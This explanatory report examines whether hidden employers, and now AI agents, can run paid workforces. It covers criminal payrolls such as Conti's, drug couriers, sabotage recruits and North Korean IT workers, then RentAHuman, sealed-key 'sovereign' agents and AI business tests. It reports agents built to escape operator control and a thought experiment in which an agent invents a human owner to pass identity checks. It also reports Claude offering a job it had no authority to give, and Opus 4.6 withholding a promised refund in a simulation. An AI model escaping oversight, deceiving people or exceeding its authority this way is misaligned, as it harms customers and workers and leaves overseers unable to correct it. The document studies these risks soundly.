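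Other DAOs pay people directly. One is dOrg, whose members build software for other DAOs. *A Decision Model for Decentralized Autonomous Organization Platform Selection* (2021) lists what dOrg needed from its own platform, including a way for token holders to become contractors by proposing projects for the DAO to fund, and a way for members to vote on service contracts.

A contractor in such a DAO may have no official boss but still depend on a few influential members for their next project's funding. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* draws on interviews with 10 DAO participants and two focus groups of about a dozen each. Participants said that members often voted alike because of peer pressure, trust in well-known figures and the influence of "whales", who hold very large numbers of tokens.

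DAOs often pay in tokens they create themselves, which are riskier than USDC. *Costly Signalling in DAOs* (2024) places such pay between cash and equity. A fixed wage leaves most of the risk with the employer, so workers can expect lower average pay but know what they will get. A worker who agrees to 1,000 tokens at $3 each expects $3,000, but receives $1,500 if the price halves before the worker can sell them. The paper notes that many people join DAOs for a shared purpose and will accept high risk and give up immediate income. It also finds that DAOs lack almost all the usual institutions for hiring.

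Some DAOs offer bounties, which are fixed payments for completed tasks. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) warns that bounties often suit long-term software contributors badly, because they must spend a lot of time learning the code before they can finish anything. It also treats the relationship between DAO work and employment rights as an open research question. According to *NFT Games* (2026), only a few players in blockchain games run by DAOs have the professional skills to earn money as contributors, and the lack of law on such jobs exposes them to labor abuse and fraud.

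These studies mostly describe skilled people who accept unusual terms because they believe in a project or hope its token will rise in value. An employer that needed 1,000 people for routine work could not rely on either motive.

### Conti's salaried staff

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups, in response to Russia's invasion. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) used the chats and public bitcoin records to reconstruct Conti's payroll.

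Conti's main chat server held messages sent from 463 usernames between June 2020 and February 2022. This is only a rough guide to the number of staff, because one person can use several names and some users were probably affiliates, who attacked victims in return for a share of the ransom.

In a message to Conti's leader, stern, a manager known as mango listed a main team of 52 people, 16 reverse engineers and three smaller teams. This part of the group had 81 people, including one who had not yet started. Their monthly salaries came to $146,294, or about $1,800 each, slightly more than the $1,500 a month that Marta earns.

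Gray and colleagues also found $21.9 million in payments to 419 addresses that staff had used for salaries. Over the 20 months of chats, this averages about $1.1 million a month, more than seven times mango's budget. Other teams and highly paid managers probably account for much of the difference. One manager, tramp, received about $1.2 million at addresses linked to that name. Some of the addresses may also have received money that was not salary.

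Conti recruited on underground forums and ordinary Russian job sites. Some of the programmers and administrators it hired did not know what their employer did, or even its name. They asked why they had to take their pay in crypto and communicate only by encrypted messages. Managers gave vague answers or lied, for example by saying the company tested big clients' security. Conti apparently had no front company to make these stories more believable.

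Conti shows that people will do salaried office work for an employer they cannot identify, at fairly ordinary pay. But keeping them working took a lot of management. The five best-connected users on the chat server were all managers. They assigned work, answered questions, approved expenses and reminded staff to send their wallet addresses before payday. Gray and colleagues concluded that these managers were probably Conti's most important members.

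In August 2021, before the main leak in 2022, a disgruntled affiliate published Conti's training materials. After the 2022 leak, the United States offered a $10 million reward for information about Conti's members. In February 2023, it joined the United Kingdom in sanctioning seven people who also appeared in the leaked chats. The group had dropped the Conti name by then, but its members may have continued working together. Conti had succeeded an earlier group, Ryuk, and shared members with another, Trickbot.

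A ransomware group can reduce its payroll by relying more on affiliates. Among 17 Conti ransom payments that showed a clear split, the group most often kept 20 percent and left the affiliate 80 percent. LockBit, another ransomware group, recruited affiliates through a $777 entry-level program, according to *Inside LockBit* (2025). Affiliates on commission need less supervision than salaried programmers, but a leak exposed LockBit too, revealing its invitations, its negotiations with victims and passwords as weak as "Lockbit123".

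### Couriers for Russian-language drug markets

Most people in Russia who buy illegal drugs now order them online, pay in crypto and collect them from hiding places where couriers have left them. The markets resemble legal shopping sites, with thousands of independent shops that pay rent and commission to a platform. Hydra, the largest platform, operated from 2015 until April 2022. *Breaking Klad* (Daly and Shortis, 2024) reports that when Hydra closed, it had at least 4,500 active shops, which employed tens of thousands of couriers and online staff.

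Hydra's workforce was divided among many employers. Even if its shops had 45,000 workers in total, the average would have been only ten per shop. One shop owner interviewed for the report reported having 40 couriers in two cities, three people who packaged drugs, three online operators, a trainer and a troubleshooter. Another claimed 300 employees and a management team of 15. Neither account comes with independent proof.

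Couriers earned about 800 to 1,000 rubles ($8.50 to $10.70) for each package they hid. A former courier reported earning about 50,000 rubles ($535) a week, more than double the average Russian wage. Shops advertised on the markets and on Telegram, a messaging service. Many couriers had been customers, and most were young and wanted money for debts, drugs or goods such as phones.

The owner with 40 couriers barely knew who they were. When one disappeared, the owner could not tell whether the person had been arrested, overdosed or stolen the stock. Only one person who had worked there a year earlier remained. The owner said the business now took little time to manage, but eight other people were doing much of the managing.

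A drug shop cannot sue a courier who steals from it. Most shops, while staying anonymous themselves, therefore demanded a deposit or, from people who could not afford one, photographs of their identity documents. Some hired enforcers, who used those documents to find couriers suspected of theft or poor work. The enforcers beat and humiliated these couriers and circulated videos to frighten others, and at least one courier died.

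Police also found couriers much more easily than owners, because couriers had to carry drugs in public. Prison terms of five to ten years are common. One shop owner estimated that the police closed only five or six of the thousands of shops each year and almost never arrested the owners. The German police, with American help, shut down Hydra by seizing its servers.

The work continued after Hydra closed. Four large markets replaced it within two years, and Daly and Shortis report revenue of about $1.5 billion for Russian markets at the end of 2023, compared with $1.7 billion for Hydra alone in 2021. Couriers could move to another platform because the local shops, suppliers and customers remained.

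Crypto made this trade easier but may not have been essential to it. In Belarus, buyers on similar markets usually paid into an administrator's bank account through a cash machine, according to interviews in *New psychoactive substances in Eurasia*. The interviews cover customers' payments, so they don't show how the couriers were paid.

### People recruited online for sabotage

Since 2022, people working for Russia have recruited Europeans through Telegram and other services for jobs ranging from graffiti to arson. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has counted 151 incidents up to February 2026 and identified 172 perpetrators. Its *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports that about 95 percent of them had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Almost all wanted money, including many who supported the Kremlin.

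Most of these people were more like casual workers than staff. According to *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, by the British security think tank RUSI, recruiters offered a few dollars for graffiti, about $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. They paid most often in crypto, but also used cash, bank transfers and goods. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania received a used car instead of the promised €10,000, and several other recruits received nothing.

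Recruits often could not tell whether they were working for criminals or a secret service, because they were hired through long chains of middlemen, according to a German security official cited in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*. Ideological supporters were usually better informed. Of the 26 perpetrators whom ICCT classed as clearly pro-Kremlin, all but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence.

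The known payments were small and fairly simple. In 2024 a Canadian teenager, Laken Pavan, received about $600 in bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland and had to travel from Denmark to Poland to cash it out. In another case, three people each received about $1,000 in USDT from the same broker's wallet. Investigators could connect them through that wallet, but RUSI notes that authorities typically identify such payment channels only after arrests.

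Recruiters who paid strangers online still needed local managers. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes a network in which one middleman arranged jobs and helped turn cash into crypto, while another vetted recruits, oversaw payments and dealt with a Russian handler. The second reportedly made €10,000 in commissions over two years. Officials quoted in European Pravda's *Media* (2026) say recruiters from the Wagner mercenary group already had a strong online following and understood their audience. Russia's domestic security service used criminal and diaspora networks, which were less effective at recruiting large numbers.

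Some recruits also needed training in person. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia recruits Europeans with cash and trips for sabotage missions* (2026), which summarizes Politico reporting, describes camps in the Balkans for people who had accepted what looked like a paid outdoor trip. About 90 percent of the perpetrators in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, so even short jobs often required coordination.

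Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. It adds that using intermediaries saved money but reduced competence and secrecy. A failed attack can still frighten people and occupy the police, so Russia may accept a failure rate that would ruin a business.

Advertising reached far more people than the size of the known workforce would suggest. The Insider reports that the news outlet Vot Tak has counted more than 20 million posts with concealed offers of sabotage work in job-search chats since the start of 2026. The same offer can appear in thousands of chats, so the total doesn't measure the number of separate jobs. It shows that recruiters can advertise almost without limit, but not how many people accept.

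### North Korea's hidden remote workers

North Korea's IT workers pose as people from other countries to get remote jobs, then send most of their pay to the North Korean state. Here the workers conceal who they are, while the employers are usually lawful companies that have passed their own banks' checks.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments, estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of these workers were abroad in early 2025, mostly in China, and that 450 to 1,200 worked from North Korea. The team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that they earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* gives a figure near the top of that range.

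The estimates of headcount and revenue are hard to reconcile. MSMT reports average earnings of about $10,000 a month, so 1,450 to 3,200 workers would earn $174 million to $384 million a year. Even 3,200 workers would each have to average almost $21,000 a month to reach $800 million. MSMT calls its headcount conservative, and a United Nations panel had estimated 3,000 to 10,000 workers overseas in 2023. MSMT may have undercounted the workers, or the highest revenue estimates may be too high.

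North Korea assigns its IT workers to teams, each with a manager who must meet quotas of at least $10,000 per worker a month. Workers may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent of their earnings, or $500 to $1,000 a month at that quota. The Ministry of State Security helps deter workers abroad from defecting. A UN resolution required other countries to send nearly all North Korean workers home by December 2019, but the MSMT still found IT teams in at least eight countries. A government that can post people abroad and punish them if they leave can sustain such a workforce for much longer than an ordinary criminal group can.

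The workers depend on outsiders even with a state behind them. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued in July, says the workers increasingly have other people attend interviews and even meet employers in person. Many employers pay into the bank account of a third party, who keeps a fee and passes on the rest. A hidden organization can therefore sometimes hire a person with a valid identity and a bank account instead of avoiding banks altogether. This arrangement resembles a company with a human in charge in name only.

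Crypto is one of several ways North Korean IT workers' income moves. The U.S. Treasury says a businessman in Vietnam converted about $2.5 million into crypto for North Koreans over two years, a tiny part of their estimated income. According to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) documents many such episodes but does not show how they fit together into one financial network. The share of the workers' income that passes through crypto is therefore uncertain.

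Employers discover some of these workers through inconsistencies, such as a face that does not match the identity document or an account that several people seem to use. After being dismissed, some workers have tried to get rehired by the same company under other invented identities, and since late 2024 more of them have threatened to release a former employer's data. One worker used at least 12 identities, so a count of suspicious accounts could greatly overstate the number of workers.

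### What crypto supplied and what managers supplied

| Workforce | Known size | Pay | Duration | Who was in charge | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful DAOs | No reliable count | Often the DAO's own tokens | Ongoing | Token holders, with large holders often influential | They operate openly |
| Conti | 463 user names, including 81 people on one manager's payroll | About $1,800 a month on that payroll | About two years under that name | A leader and team managers | Leaked chats |
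| Drug couriers | Tens of thousands, with up to 300 staff at one shop | About $535 a week | Seven years on Hydra, then on its successors | Shop owners and operators | Couriers' arrests and public advertising |
| Sabotage recruits | 172 identified | Usually a few hundred to a few thousand euros per job | Often one job, in a campaign since 2022 | Russian handlers and middlemen | Mostly arrests and investigations |
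| North Korean IT workers | About 1,450 to 3,200 | As little as $500 to $1,000 of each $10,000 earned | Continuing years after a 2019 deadline to send them home | State agencies and team managers | Employers, online platforms and governments |

The example employer with 1,000 contractors would be larger than any of the non-state criminal employers whose size is known. Crypto let those employers collect money and pay people, often across borders, without a bank account in their own names. It did not remove the practical limits on how many people a hidden organization could manage.

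Trust was one of those limits. Conti needed its programmers to return every month, so it had to pay them regularly and give them some explanation of their work. Sabotage recruiters could break their promises because they rarely needed the same person for long. An employer that wanted experienced staff could not keep cheating them, even if none of them could take it to court.

Conti's managers and the drug shops' operators supervised mostly by message, assigning tasks, settling disputes and arranging pay, and many workers never met them. A language model could plausibly send many of the same messages, and workers would have little way of knowing. But these cases show only that people accepted orders from an unknown manager, not that software could judge a programmer's work or calm a suspicious employee as well as Conti's managers did. AI agents that already hire people through marketplaces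 such as RentAHuman provide more direct evidence.

Threats were harder to make without people. Drug shops used enforcers, and North Korea used its security service. A lawful employer can use contracts and courts to deal with theft, but an organization without a legal identity generally cannot sue. It could avoid the problem by giving workers nothing valuable to steal and paying only for finished work. That would work better for translation than for a job that requires expensive equipment or access to the treasury.

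People close to the work supplied local knowledge. Couriers knew their own towns, middlemen found recruits whom a handler abroad could not easily assess, and North Korea's proxies could attend meetings with the right face and documents. An AI system could hire such people too, but each of them could steal from it, deceive it or describe it to the police.

### The cases nobody has found

Investigators can study the criminal workforces because someone leaked their records, seized their servers or caught their workers. Organizations that avoided this are missing from the evidence. The gap can be large. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its February update, 29 had taken place before the new monitoring period began. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but ICCT lists only 15 incidents there over four years. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, and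 investigators rarely identify the perpetrators.

The undiscovered cases probably involve smaller workforces, which are easier to hide, and more harmless work, which attracts less attention. A ransomware group's victims call the police, but an anonymous payer that buys ordinary translations might give nobody a reason to investigate. The known cases may therefore overstate how quickly such an employer would be exposed.

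They may also overstate how often a human is in charge. Investigators look for people, so if they found only a wallet and a user name, they would probably record an unidentified handler even if the handler was a program. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence against a small workforce of this kind, but stronger evidence against a workforce of thousands, which would be much harder to keep secret.

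## AI systems that already hire people

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people openly through RentAHuman, a website built for that purpose. Its job listings are public, so researchers can study this market without relying on leaks or arrests. So far, most listings are for small errands rather than staff jobs, and only a few of the buyers are agents.

### How an agent pays

An AI agent usually pays through wallet software that keeps a secret key. To pay a translator, the agent gives the software an address and an amount. The software then signs the transfer with that key, as it would for a person.

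The oldest kind of Ethereum account is controlled by a single key, so an agent that has the key can spend everything in the account. In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a newer kind of account, which is a smart contract that can enforce rules. They treat the rules as a function that takes the agent, the proposed transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny".

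An employer could use such an account to let an agent pay each worker up to $1,500, and all workers together up to $10,000 a day, until December 31. The account would block any payment that exceeded these limits or came after that date. Whoever can change the limits ultimately controls the agent's spending.

Creating one of these accounts takes about 18 times as much computation as a simple transfer of Ether, but the owner pays for it only once. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final, although developers often use draft standards.

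Agents can also pay for online services without opening an account at each one. A method called x402 uses the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which had been almost unused. For example, when an agent requests a page of market data, the website replies with the code and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached and receives the data.

Faridi (2026) reports in *Payouts.com And Casper Build On-Chain Rails for AI Agent Payments* that two organizations plan to use x402 so that agents no longer depend on "borrowed human credentials". One of them, Payouts.com, sells a wallet for agents, but every agent that uses it runs under a verified principal, and the customer controls the agent's right to sign.

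### Who funds it, hosts it and can switch it off

Usually, a person or company puts the first money into the agent's wallet, pays for the model and the server, and decides what the agent should do. The agent may later earn enough to cover its costs.

An agent that can keep itself running for a long time may still be unable to afford one full-time worker. Suppose it has $3,000, earns $25 a day, and spends $40 a day on its model and server. It loses $15 a day, so it can run for 200 days without more money. Hiring one contractor at $1,500 a month would add about $50 a day to its costs, and the money would last only 46 days.

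Agents can also spend from conventional accounts. Stripe's *Treasury for agents* describes how a business connects an AI assistant such as Claude to its Stripe account. A person signs in, grants the assistant permission and enables the connection. On a team's Claude plan, an owner must first add the Stripe connector.

Some developers have the agent generate its key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs code without letting the machine's owner read or change it. They do this so that no one, including the person who launched the agent, can copy the key or sign in the agent's place.

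| What the agent needs | Ordinary agent | Agent with a sealed key |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key | The operator can usually copy it or move the money | Nobody outside the sealed hardware can use it |
| First money | The operator | The person who launches it, or buyers of its token |
| Language model | A provider that can close the operator's account | A provider or a network of computers that sells access |
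| Server | The operator or a hosting company can switch it off | The machine's owner can switch it off, but copies may run elsewhere |
| USDC or USDT | The issuer can freeze it | The issuer can freeze it |

The sealed hardware prevents the operator from controlling the key, but the agent still depends on other companies. To survive the loss of one machine, an agent would need a second one that could recover or share its key, and enough money to pay for both.

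### Sovereign agents

Botao Amber Hu, a researcher and designer, has co-written several papers about agents that nobody can easily control. For *Trustless Autonomy*, published in 2025, Hu, Yuhan Liu and Helena Rong interviewed experts, founders and developers who work on such agents. Supporters like these agents because users don't have to trust a company or an operator. *Trustless Autonomy* points out that this goal conflicts with the unreliability of language models, because an operator who cannot interfere with an agent also cannot correct its mistakes.

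Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, call an agent "sovereign" when its independence comes from the technology it runs on rather than from a policy its operator chose. Responsibility for such an agent is spread among the model provider, the hardware maker, the network that runs it and the holders of its tokens, and none of them can see inside the agent's sealed hardware.

Their main real-world example is Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, create tokens to raise money, and produce new agents. *Spore in the Wild*, a 2025 case study by Hu and Rong, follows these agents as they compete for money. Hu and Fangting report that some agents survived and others died out, and that descendants of the same agents came to behave differently.

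Spore.fun shows that agents can hold keys and raise money with little supervision. But people designed and launched the system, and its agents raised the money by selling tokens to people. An employer would need steadier income than token sales to meet a monthly payroll.

An agent can also lose its human principal by accident. The owner might die or lose the keys, or the DAO in charge might stop voting. Dana's translation agency was in a similar position in its third year. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", like domestic animals that have returned to the wild. A feral agent stops when it runs out of money, but it can start again if anyone sends it more.

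The paper explores a possible remedy through a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and an heir. If the owner dies and the heir doesn't claim the agent, verified humans vote on a new owner. If that vote fails, the agent passes to a community-run commons.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own rule, using language models to help play both sides. A thief could fake an owner's death to take over a valuable agent, and an heir might have a motive to cause the death. More witnesses and waiting periods would help, but they would bring back the kind of institutions that blockchains were supposed to replace. In the last round, an agent appears to comply by inventing a human owner and hiring people to pass the biometric checks.

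This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show that an agent could carry out the plan. It identifies a problem that FinCEN also faces with straw men, because a rule that requires a human name gives people a reason to supply a false one. The paper also acknowledges that outsiders would keep some control, since websites could refuse to list a feral agent's services and stablecoin issuers could freeze its money.

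### RentAHuman's sign-ups and completed work

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on February 1, 2026. Liteplo, whom Gizmodo describes as a crypto software engineer, built the site in a day and a half with AI help.

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how AI agents hire people through the site RentAHuman. A developer connects an agent to the site through one of two software interfaces. The agent can then search for people by location, skill and hourly rate, and either message someone or post a public job, called a bounty. The site holds the payment while the worker does the job and sends back proof, such as a photo tagged with the time or place. The agent checks the proof and releases the money.

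The Decoder reported that the site had 10,000 users within its first 48 hours, and Gizmodo soon cited the site's own count of 70,000. According to TechStory, Liteplo acknowledged that these figures might include duplicate accounts and incomplete registrations.

| Time in 2026 | Registered people, by the site's count | Evidence of work |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 539,000 | 303 public listings on February 20, of which 37 had the status "completed" |
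| March | About 590,000 | More than 5,500 jobs done, according to Tani |
| May 31 | No count in the audit | 980 listings found, more than half of them cancelled |
| July | 776,000 | No count in the July account |
| Early December | 787,000 | No count on the home page |

By March the site had about 5,500 completed jobs, or one for every 107 people registered. Even if each job had gone to a different person, fewer than 1 percent would have worked. At $25 each, the median price in the February listings, the jobs would have paid about $137,500 in total, less than a tenth of one month's payroll for the example employer with 1,000 contractors.

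New registrations have since slowed to about 11,000 between July and December, compared with hundreds of thousands in the site's first two weeks. Becher reported 11,300 active bounties in March, but there may have been fewer separate jobs, because that figure may count places for workers.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that on February 20 the site's home page gave a total of 12,049 bounties, while its public feed contained only 303. Those 303 bounties offered exactly 12,049 places between them. A single listing could offer 500 people $1 each to follow a social media account.

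A listing marked "completed" is also weak evidence that anyone got paid. Of the 37 completed listings, 35 showed no places filled, and requesters could close listings by hand. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some requesters take applicants' work and disappear, though a single test cannot show how common that is.

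Reece Rogers, a WIRED reporter, fared no better. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. An agent named Adi later offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to the AI company Anthropic, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Rogers earned nothing in two days. Becher notes that he thought human founders were closely directing supposedly independent agents to advertise their startups.

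RentAHuman may have earned much of its early income from workers. Y Combinator, the startup investor that accepted the company in spring 2026, published a profile titled *RentAHuman* in which Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. The site takes a cut of completed jobs, but the only subscription Becher describes is the $9.99 a month that workers pay for a verified account. About 2,000 of those subscriptions would produce $20,000 a month.

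### How many of the employers are AI

RentAHuman records whether someone posted a job through its web page or through a software interface. In the February study, 204 of the 303 listings came through the web page. The other 99 came through the software interface and belonged to 28 separate accounts or access keys.

That figure is not a count of AI employers, because people can also post through the software interfaces and an agent can operate the web page like a person. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for other signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs a median of 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which a person would be unlikely to write.

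The jobs varied. An agent called Clawdia posted a job to meet a person outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, called Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote, "I need a body." An account named Cursor Agent posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor. A system called GroundAssist posted a request for people to phone a public library, check its opening hours and report the answer to a computer.

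These examples make it plausible that software wrote and posted some jobs without a person checking each one, but the software may still have had an operator. GroundAssist, for instance, looks like a product that someone built to check facts by telephone. The share of jobs posted through software fell to about 24 percent after the first week.

Workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. The site's label for the type of requester was "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 posted through software. One account used the names User, Claude and AnalogLabor at different times.

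The labels were more varied by May 31, when YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, all but one from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that didn't request work left 779. Of these, 676 had a human label, 72 had a label linking them to an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other".

The 72 agent or bot listings came from 20 displayed names. One name accounted for half of the listings and also appeared on 13 listings labeled as human. Different requesters can use the same name, and one requester can use several, so 20 is only a rough guide to how many agents were hiring. But it is far below the large number of AI employers that the site's publicity suggests.

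Agents seemed to post different kinds of work than people did. Three-quarters of the agent or bot listings required work in the physical world, compared with 45 percent of the human ones. Much of the difference may come from research fieldwork, which accounted for 30 of the 72 agent or bot listings. YeckehZaare treats the comparison as a hypothesis because the labels are unverified and few names were involved.

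Competitors show little sign of hidden demand. On the day of the audit, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none. In August, Human Pages had none and GoHireHumans had four. Another competitor, RentHuman.com, pays workers in crypto. TrustMRR's *RentHuman.com* page, which tracks the startup's income, listed $92 in total revenue since February as of November 23.

### How RentAHuman pays and whom it identifies

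RentAHuman began as a crypto business but soon added ordinary payment methods. At launch, The Decoder reported that workers would receive stablecoins. By March, Becher listed the payment options as crypto, the payments company Stripe and site credits. A lawyer's commentary in JURIST, based on a July check of the payment page, reported that money moved through ordinary card and bank transfers.

Most prices were in ordinary money from the start. In the February study, 278 listings were priced in US dollars, 12 in euros and 13 in crypto (eight in Ether, three in USDC and two in bitcoin). A job priced in dollars could still pay out in USDC, so these figures don't show how payments were made. But requesters who could choose a currency rarely priced jobs in a stablecoin, even when software posted a third of the jobs.

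The move toward cards and banks excludes some workers. The lawyer signed up from Iran and got a message that bounties were not available there. Stablecoins can reach people whose banks cannot receive international transfers, but they might not have helped in this case, because RentAHuman is based in San Francisco and US sanctions apply to American companies whatever currency they use.

In December, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, told customers to check a worker's profile verification before choosing them and to release the payment after approving the work. It gave workers no advice on checking who had hired them. The police could probably trace a card payment, since the customer has usually passed a bank's identity checks, but the worker may see only a name like Clawdia.

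Workers are often asked to reveal much more. In the May audit, 31 percent of the 779 listings asked for something that identified the worker, 37 percent for a photo and 24 percent for the use of an online account. YeckehZaare studied only what the listings requested, so some workers may have refused. Still, a worker who completes several of these jobs could give an unknown employer their face, name and location.

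### An AI-managed laundromat and an office shop

RentAHuman has also tested AI as a manager. Y Combinator's profile of the company mentions an "AI-managed laundromat", one of several experiments meant to show how agents hire workers, spend money and recover from mistakes. The profile gives no results and doesn't name the holder of the laundromat's lease or bank account. An AI system cannot be a party to a lease, contract or bank agreement, so one of RentAHuman's team of three or a business partner probably signed whatever the laundromat needed.

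In Project Vend, Anthropic's AI model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Claude chose the products, set the prices, and dealt with suppliers and customers. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves, and Claude could ask for their help at an hourly rate.

The shop needed no lease because it was in Anthropic's office, and its human helpers already worked for Andon Labs, so Claude managed some of their work without employing them. The two companies could also correct Claude's mistakes. At one point, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. The shop started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 after roughly a month.

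Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the shop had largely stopped losing money after newer versions of Claude took over, but hiring was still a problem. When someone reported a theft, Claude offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claude had no authority to hire anyone, and people at Anthropic told it so. An agent paying from its own wallet might have hired that person before anyone noticed.

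### Tests of earning money and passing identity checks

AI systems have become much better at running a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs gives a model $500 and has it run an imaginary vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, finished with about $5,000 on average. Opus 4.6 came out less than three months later and finished with about $8,000.

Opus 4.6 made some of that money dishonestly, for example by promising a customer a refund and not sending it. Developers have since released stronger models, so Opus 4.6's score probably understates what AI can now earn in this test. But a simulated vending business does not have to persuade a real bank, landlord or employee to deal with it. Success in the test suggests that an agent could make good business decisions, but doesn't show that it could keep 1,000 people at work.

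RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, is the most relevant public test for identity checks. It measures skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without help, including getting money and computing power. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but models struggled with know-your-customer checks.

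In December 2025 the institute reported that success in its self-copying tests had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent. This rise makes the weak results from April 2025 a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. It does not show how often a current model would pass an identity check, because the tests cover much more than that.

A payer can also rely on a person with a valid identity, as North Korea's IT workers do. Mehta and Deshkumar found five listings, all posted through software, for people to register with crypto exchanges and other financial platforms. The worker had to pass the platform's identity check and received $3 to $5 in crypto, while the requester presumably collected a referral bonus. Another listing offered $60 an hour for impersonating someone in job interviews.

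Human fraudsters may have written all of these. Whoever wrote them, the exchange would still record the worker's real name. Mehta and Deshkumar also found that simple rules could have stopped much of the abuse on RentAHuman. Seven filters based on wording, price and the number of places caught 51 of the suspicious listings and flagged one harmless listing.

### Whether software needs its own money

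Many people who build agents think crypto is the natural money for software. With a crypto key, an agent can pay without a passport, buy from a service it has never dealt with, and make payments too small for a card. According to Stripe's *Machine payments*, a business can accept as little as 0.01 USDC from an agent and can tally charges for work in fractions of a cent before settling the bill. Card companies often charge a fixed fee of around 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent payment would be about 30 times the payment itself.

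This argument is good for programs that buy data from each other thousands of times a day, but weaker for wages. The median job in the February study paid $25, and one of the example employer's contractors costs $1,500 a month. Cards and bank transfers can handle both amounts, and Stripe lets businesses accept both card and stablecoin payments from agents.

The opposing view is that an agent is still spending someone else's money. A Stripe customer grants the agent access, a company backs Project Vend, and RentAHuman's agents usually work for a business or developer who connected them to the site. In each case a person can take away the agent's money, model or server. Crypto may make the payments easier, but a human could have arranged them without it.

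The second view fits the evidence on hiring better so far. The main exception is the sovereign agent, whose creator deliberately gives up control of the key. Spore.fun shows that such agents can raise money, and RentAHuman shows that software can post a job and pay for it. There appears to be no public case that combines the two, with an agent paying regular staff from a wallet that no person controls.

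With existing technology, an agent with a sealed key could pay a few translators in USDC today if it had enough income and they were willing to accept it. RentAHuman's public records would be of little help in finding such an agent, because in February the site would have listed both an agent with no owner and a founder testing a new product as "human".
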